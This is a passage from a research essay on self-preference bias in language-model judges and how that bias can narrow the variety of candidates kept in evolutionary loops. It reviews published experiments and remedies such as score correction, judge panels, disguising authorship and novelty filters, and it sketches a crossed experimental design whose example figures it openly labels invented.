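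In each session, a model chose among 15 pictures at a time for 20 generations, then published one to a shared archive. The team varied how many of its earlier steps the model could see, and also ran a version that chose at random. The table gives the covering radius for the pictures and for their captions. A larger radius means more variety.

| Who chose | Earlier steps visible | Variety of pictures | Variety of captions |
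|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | — | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model | 0 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Model | 1 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model | 2 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Model | 10 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Model | 20 | 0.595 | 0.697 |

In the default setting, where the model could see one earlier step, its archive was as varied as the random one. Its pictures were about 14% less varied with no memory and about 16% less varied with ten steps. The selecting model can therefore narrow an archive on its own, but how much depends on how many earlier steps it sees. Memory length doesn't have a simple effect, since the pictures were more varied with 20 steps than with 10.

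The comparison may make random choice look better than it is, because a random archive probably contains more meaningless patterns, and these can lie far apart in the embedding. On a measure of recognisable objects, the model's archives scored slightly higher than the random ones at every memory length except ten steps, where they scored slightly lower. The experiment doesn't test self-preference either, because no language model drew the pictures.

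In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) kept the language model as the generator and replaced the judge with a payment rule. In each run, 20 agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the same model created a replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

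One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for every token they wrote. In a neutral control, the software replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Founding lines left, out of 20 | Share of the largest line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 5.1 | 47% |
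| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 6.7 | 32% |

In the neutral control, which had no selection, about 13 of the 20 lines of descent disappeared through the chance loss that any small population suffers. Without this control, a reader might attribute those losses to selection. The charge per token removed about five more lines. The two conditions are comparable because agents were replaced at nearly the same rate in both, about two per round.

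The fines look weaker partly because they caused fewer bankruptcies, only 0.74 per round. With so little turnover, chance alone would have removed fewer lines than it did in the neutral control. The fines may therefore have removed more lines than the difference between 5.1 and 6.7.

The generator needs its own control because rewriting alone may raise accuracy. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, apparently because Claude tended to make the instructions more elaborate whenever it rewrote them. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so it may be partly chance. But if it is real, some of the 57-point gain under fines would also have come from the rewriting.

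The number of surviving lines doesn't measure how different the instructions are, because two lines may become similar and one line may branch into several styles. The experiment shows how to separate selection from chance and from the generator's habits, but an experimenter would also have to measure how different the texts themselves are.

### A crossed experiment

These experiments contain parts of a design that could isolate the judge's narrowing. Earle and colleagues compared a selecting model with random choice, but did not use a language model as the generator. The self-training study had two generators and a random filter, but did not measure how close the outputs were to the evaluator's style. The market experiment had a neutral control but no judge. A full design would cross at least two generator families with judges from the same families.

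For the sandbox loop, it could work like this:

1. Build one starting archive and give an identical copy to every loop.
2. Run a Qwen generator with a Qwen judge, with a Gemma judge and with random selection. Do the same with a Gemma generator. Every loop generates and keeps the same number of runs per generation.
3. In each generation, have people who don't know the condition sort a sample of the retained runs into kinds.
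4. Measure how close the archive is to each judge's own style. Before the experiment, collect several hundred unselected runs from each model and train a simple classifier, unrelated to either judge, to tell them apart. Then record the share of the archive that it labels Qwen-like or Gemma-like.

The figures in the next table are invented. Every loop starts with 40 kinds of run, and the table shows how many remain after 20 generations, with the Qwen-like share in brackets.

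| Generator | Random selection | Qwen judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 24 kinds (80%) | 14 kinds (90%) | 18 kinds (72%) |
| Gemma | 26 kinds (20%) | 20 kinds (30%) | 16 kinds (12%) |

With random selection instead of a judge, the two generators keep an average of 25 of the original 40 kinds. They keep 19 when the judge comes from the other family and 15 when judge and generator share a family. Of the 25 kinds lost in the matched loops, the generator and chance account for 15, selection by any judge for 6, and the match between judge and generator for 4.

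Someone who ran only the Qwen generator with the Qwen judge would see a drop from 40 to 14 and might attribute the whole drop to self-preference.

The Qwen judge raises the Qwen-like share by 10 percentage points with either generator, and the Gemma judge lowers it by 8, so each judge shifts the archive towards its own style. If both judges had raised the share, the likelier explanation would be a preference common to both, perhaps for tidy commentary that is more frequent in Qwen's runs. Variety and closeness to the judge's style can also change separately, since an archive could lose half its kinds without becoming more like either judge.

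To separate the generator's effect from chance, the experimenter could add a loop that copies randomly chosen runs without rewriting them. If that loop kept 34 kinds, chance would explain 6 of the first 15 losses, and the generator's rewriting would explain the other 9.

An unreliable judge could distort the comparison. If the Gemma judge's verdict often changes with the order of the runs, its selection is partly random and may preserve more variety than the Qwen judge's. Comparing both judges on both generators cancels out this effect only if it is the same for each generator's runs. The experimenter should therefore also report how often each judge's verdict changes when the order is swapped, and how often it picks the run people prefer in pairs where people clearly agree.

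The design needs many complete loops, because runs within one loop share ancestors and are not independent evidence. In the earlier model of a 20-cell archive with duels, the judge-like style took over in 88% of loops with a slightly biased judge and 50% with a fair one. By a standard calculation, an experimenter would need roughly 22 loops per condition for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. The six conditions in the table would then take 132 loops.

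## Ways to stop a loop from settling on the judge's taste

If a crossed experiment traces the narrowing to the judge, the developer can correct the verdicts, change the judge, or change which candidates the loop keeps. Researchers have tested corrected verdicts and mixed panels only on single judgments and leaderboards, so their effect over many generations is unknown. There is some evidence on retention rules from running loops, mostly on tasks with a measurable goal. Feng warns in *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* that feedback in model training can amplify self-preference, and treats how to reduce this as an open question.

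### Correcting the verdict

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, adjust a judge's scores without using human labels. They start from the Elo system, which also rates chess players. When answers from models i and j meet, the rating of model i changes by

K × (r − σ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)),

where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, σ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) is the chance of winning that the current ratings imply, and K determines how much one result counts. Under UDA, the judge also answers the prompt itself. A small neural network compares the embeddings of the two answers with each other and with the judge's own answer. It then sets K for that comparison and replaces r with a value between 0 and 1, so a win for an answer that resembles the judge's own can count for less. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges.

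Ten models both answered prompts and judged answers. On 100 prompts that the network had not seen, the judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average before the correction, and from 15% below to 4% above after it. Training rewards this agreement between judges, so the comparison with human scores is better evidence. The judges' average correlation with those scores rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

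However, the plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings reached 0.89, so a developer who can run all ten would do better to average them. The published algorithm also doesn't list the judge's verdict among the network's inputs, so it is unclear how much the corrected ratings still depend on that verdict.

Yang and colleagues changed the judge's instructions. The judge had to choose between two equally good answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer chosen on at least three won. A familiar style should sway five specific choices less easily than one general impression. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average in the four judges with reported results, and they still recognised clearly better answers about as well as before. Having the judge explain its reasoning first did not reliably help.

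Much of that average comes from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose score fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The average reduction for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two Gemma models was only 10% to 19%, depending on how the team calculated the overall average. The method also uses more computation, and none of the five criteria rewards novelty.

### Disguising the author

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to make it harder for a judge to recognise its own answers. Their judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each answer came with a short explanation. When the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, another model replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms.

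This small change made all the judges more accurate in those cases. For four judges with published figures, the share of correct verdicts rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, for example from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral-Small. But three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

The synonyms might have reduced self-preference by making the judge's own answer worse. To check this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same altered pairs to judges that had written neither answer, and those judges' preferences changed much less. In a separate test of 500 examples, people saw no difference in quality.

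Reduced self-recognition may not fully explain the improvement. Mistral-Small improved the most of the four, yet it had identified its own answers only 8% of the time before the change. The synonyms also reduced accuracy when the judge's own answer was correct. Across both kinds of case, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, with DeepSeek-V3 falling the most (2.8%).

Mahbub and Feng also tried a more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both explanations were in the judge's own style. The judges then recognised their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often, although Mahbub and Feng had expected self-preference to fall further. When the styles are the same, a judge apparently chooses the answer that matches its own conclusion.

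They then swapped the explanations, so that each option came with the other model's explanation. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when it came with their own explanation. Style and agreement therefore both affect the verdict, and removing the effect of one still leaves the effect of the other.

Restyling computer programs gave mixed results. When another model rewrote the judge's faulty program without changing its output, Llama-3.3-70B judged more accurately against five of six opponents, but Llama-3.1-70B did so against only three. Restyling would also correct little in a loop where the judge's model generates every candidate. Mahbub and Feng did not test altering both answers.

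### Changing who judges

A panel spreads the decision over several models. According to *Who judges the judges?* (2026), Verga and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families matched human judgments better than one large judge, at a seventh of the cost. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, use a panel for the price of one judge by rotating its members. With five judges, each scores every fifth answer. The method treats a score as a sum:

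score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the average score that the full panel would give the model, α reflects how hard the question is, and β reflects chance variation in the particular answer. γ is the judge's leniency compared with the panel, and ε is what remains. The γ terms sum to zero over the panel, so they cancel when every judge scores the same number of answers.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, with five models that both answered and judged. Qwen2.5-7B came last in the panel's ranking but tied for first in its own. With five judgments per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51.3% of repeated samples, compared with 27.2% when all five judges scored the same answer and 20.0% with rotation. These figures measure agreement with the panel, not with people. Rotation cannot remove a bias that all five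 judges share, because that bias is part of μ.

In the two-style model, rotating judges averages their preferences. If one judge picks the tidy style in 55% of mixed pairs and the next picks it in 45%, the tidy share stays close to 50%. If they pick it in 58% and 52%, the tidy style spreads about as fast as under a single judge at 55%.

Rotating judges can also distort an archive that stores scores, because some judges score higher than others. GPT-5.2's answers averaged 9.7 out of 10 from Gemini 3 Flash but 7.9 from Qwen2.5-7B. A run that entered the archive with a score from Gemini would be hard to replace with a better run scored by Qwen. To avoid this, the developer would have to put the scores on a common scale or have one judge compare both runs directly.

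### Agreement between judges

Judges on a panel may agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. In one of the UDA experiments, Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the comparison with the judge's own answer but kept the training towards the average. The judges' ratings moved closer together than under the full method, but their correlation with human scores fell to 0.51, below the 0.65 of the uncorrected ratings.

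Shared mistakes also make a panel less informative than its size suggests. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. The errors of the most accurate judges were more strongly correlated, even across developers. Mixing model families did not make errors independent in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) either, at least when every judge had the same prompt.

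A majority vote can strengthen a taste that the judges share, because it averages out the random errors that slow the spread of a single judge's taste. If five judges each pick the tidy style in 55% of mixed pairs and their votes are otherwise independent, the majority picks it in 59%. The tidy share then rises from 50% to 90% in 12 generations, compared with 22 with a single judge.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with people. The judges rated 2,500 responses for verbosity and other qualities, and no judge rated models from its own developer. 151 people rated 300 of the same responses. Averaged for each model, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the people's ratings. If all three judges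 equate length with verbosity, checking whether they agree will not reveal that they do.

Part of that gap is probably noise in the human ratings, whose reliability was only 0.31. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which raises 0.44 to about 0.79. A judge that calls a long response verbose also need not prefer it. *Reliability without Validity* found a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 of its judges under a single set of pairwise instructions. A loop may therefore not settle on a taste for length, but an agreement check could miss a taste for something else in the same way.

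Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. For a loop without a task, these examples would be pairs of runs where people clearly agree on which is better, including some where the more unusual run is better.

### Changing what the loop keeps

A developer can also leave the judge unchanged but give it less influence over the archive, for example by calculating novelty instead of asking the judge to assess it. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) measures a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate. For routes between cities, the distance depends on which roads two routes share. For equations, it depends on how much their outputs differ for the same inputs. Changing how a candidate is described does not increase this distance.

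*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) tested a novelty filter in a loop that evolved programs for packing circles. The filter rejected programs whose embeddings were too close to those already in the archive, and the loop made much better progress with it. Adding a language model as a second novelty judge brought only a marginal gain, so at least for code, the loop lost little by leaving the judge out of this decision. A less drastic change would be to keep the judge but combine its score with calculated features, as Gangloff did for theorems.

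The same experiments show that selection can be too weak. The loop converged more slowly when it chose its starting programs at random than under any other rule. This was easy to see because circle packing has a measurable goal, but in a loop without a task, poor candidates could build up unnoticed.

A compromise is to have the judge reject only the worst candidates and have the loop pick at random from the rest. In the two-style model, if the loop discards the lowest-scoring fifth and copies the survivors at random, the tidy share takes about 34 generations to go from 50% to 90%, compared with 7 when only the top tenth survives. However, the archive would contain many more mediocre runs. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) uses a related rule, in which every valid program enters the archive and even low-scoring ones have some chance of becoming parents.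 Whether such a rule protects variety from a judge's taste remains untested.

The developer could also limit a judge's grounds for rejection. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge that chose freely among existing answers to mathematics and reading questions did no better than a majority vote. The same judge did best when it could overrule the default answer only with specific evidence, and it never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. That test used fixed sets of answers and no loop. An agent's run has no correct answer, but the developer could still require the judge to name a checkable fault, such as a failed command or a tool that does not exist.

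### Separate archives and restored runs

Evolutionary computing has long used separate populations, or islands, which develop in parallel and occasionally exchange members. *CUCo* (2026) starts each island from a different version of a program, and *DEI* (2026) runs models from different families in parallel.

The earlier figures for a slightly biased judge suggest that splitting an archive into islands could help. The odd notes had less than a 0.1% chance of taking over a single archive of 100 cells, but they would take over at least one of five isolated 20-cell archives in about 47% of experiments. However, each small archive loses variety faster by chance, and exchanging members lets the judge's favourite style spread between archives. Assigning a different judge to each island might work better, but nobody seems to have tested this.

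In the two-style model, fresh candidates kept the tidy share at 69%, assuming half of them were in the other style. Real generators may not supply that much variety. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) tested several ways to broaden the supply of candidates in running loops, including having a second model propose candidates too. These changes helped only occasionally, and the gains varied with the model and the random seed. Even with two models proposing, the final candidates clustered around a few underlying designs. All the changes were in place from the start, so the experiment did not test whether they could restore variety to a loop that had already narrowed.

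People with no preference between the styles could also replace the judge in some generations. If they did so in one generation out of ten, the tidy share would reach 90% in about 24 generations instead of 22. They would have more effect by restoring runs that the judge had rejected. If restored runs with odd notes made up 5% of each generation, the tidy share would settle at about 47%. With 1%, it would settle at about 90%. Restoring runs is possible only if the loop stores rejected runs instead of deleting them.

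Paying people to read the rejected runs is expensive. Yang and colleagues estimate that three annotators at $25 an hour, taking two or three minutes each, would cost $2.50 to $3.75 per chatbot answer. At the same rate, a trajectory that takes each of them 20 minutes would cost $25, and 50 trajectories per generation would cost $1,250. An archive that depends on one person's choices may also settle on that person's taste, since individual raters agreed only modestly in Contreras's study, with coefficients of 0.18 to 0.43 out of 1.

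### The remedies in the sandbox

In the hypothetical sandbox loop, the run with the clicking sensor could lose to the weather table because of its wording, because listening to weather data is unfamiliar to the judge, or by chance. The table of remedies shows which failures each one would address.

| Change | Failure it could catch | Failure it would miss | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount wins by runs that resemble the judge's own (UDA) | The weather table wins because it is what the judge's model would have done | Every judge on the panel prefers the table | Ratings of chatbots |
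| Choose on separate criteria | Tidy paragraphs improve the judge's whole impression of the table | The judge sees no point in listening to weather data, whatever the criterion | Single verdicts |
| Replace words with synonyms | The judge recognises its own model's run beside another model's | The same model produced both runs | Single verdicts |
| Rotate Qwen and Gemma judges | Only the Qwen judge prefers the table | Both judges like tidy commentary | Benchmark scores |
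| Sort runs by the files and programs they use | The sensor run has to compete with a table | Tidy commentary spreads through every category | Loops with a measurable goal, using a similar filter |
| Reject only the worst runs, then choose by chance | The sensor run narrowly loses one comparison | The sensor run disappears by chance | Proposal only |
| Keep separate archives | Tables take over the only archive | Tables spread when the archives exchange runs | Proposal only |
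| Let people restore rejected runs | The software deletes the sensor run for good | People find its notes too odd to read | Proposal only |

UDA would need adapting, because the sandbox has no prompt for the judge to answer. The judge's model could instead do its own run from the same starting point. If that run also produced a weather table, the network could use the similarity to discount the table's win, even though the same model had produced the sensor run. The network would need new training data, since its original examples were answers to chatbot prompts.

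Sorting by files and programs protects the sensor run most directly, because few other runs would use the weather logs and the audio program together. But it would protect meaningless novelty just as well. An agent that played the printer's error log through the audio program and got only hiss would also fill an empty category. To keep such runs out, the loop could require each report to include a finding that a program can check. The sensor run could pass by giving the times of the clicks, which a script could compare with the gaps in the sensor's readings. This requirement would exclude the run that produced only hiss, but it would also exclude interesting runs that had not yet led to a result.
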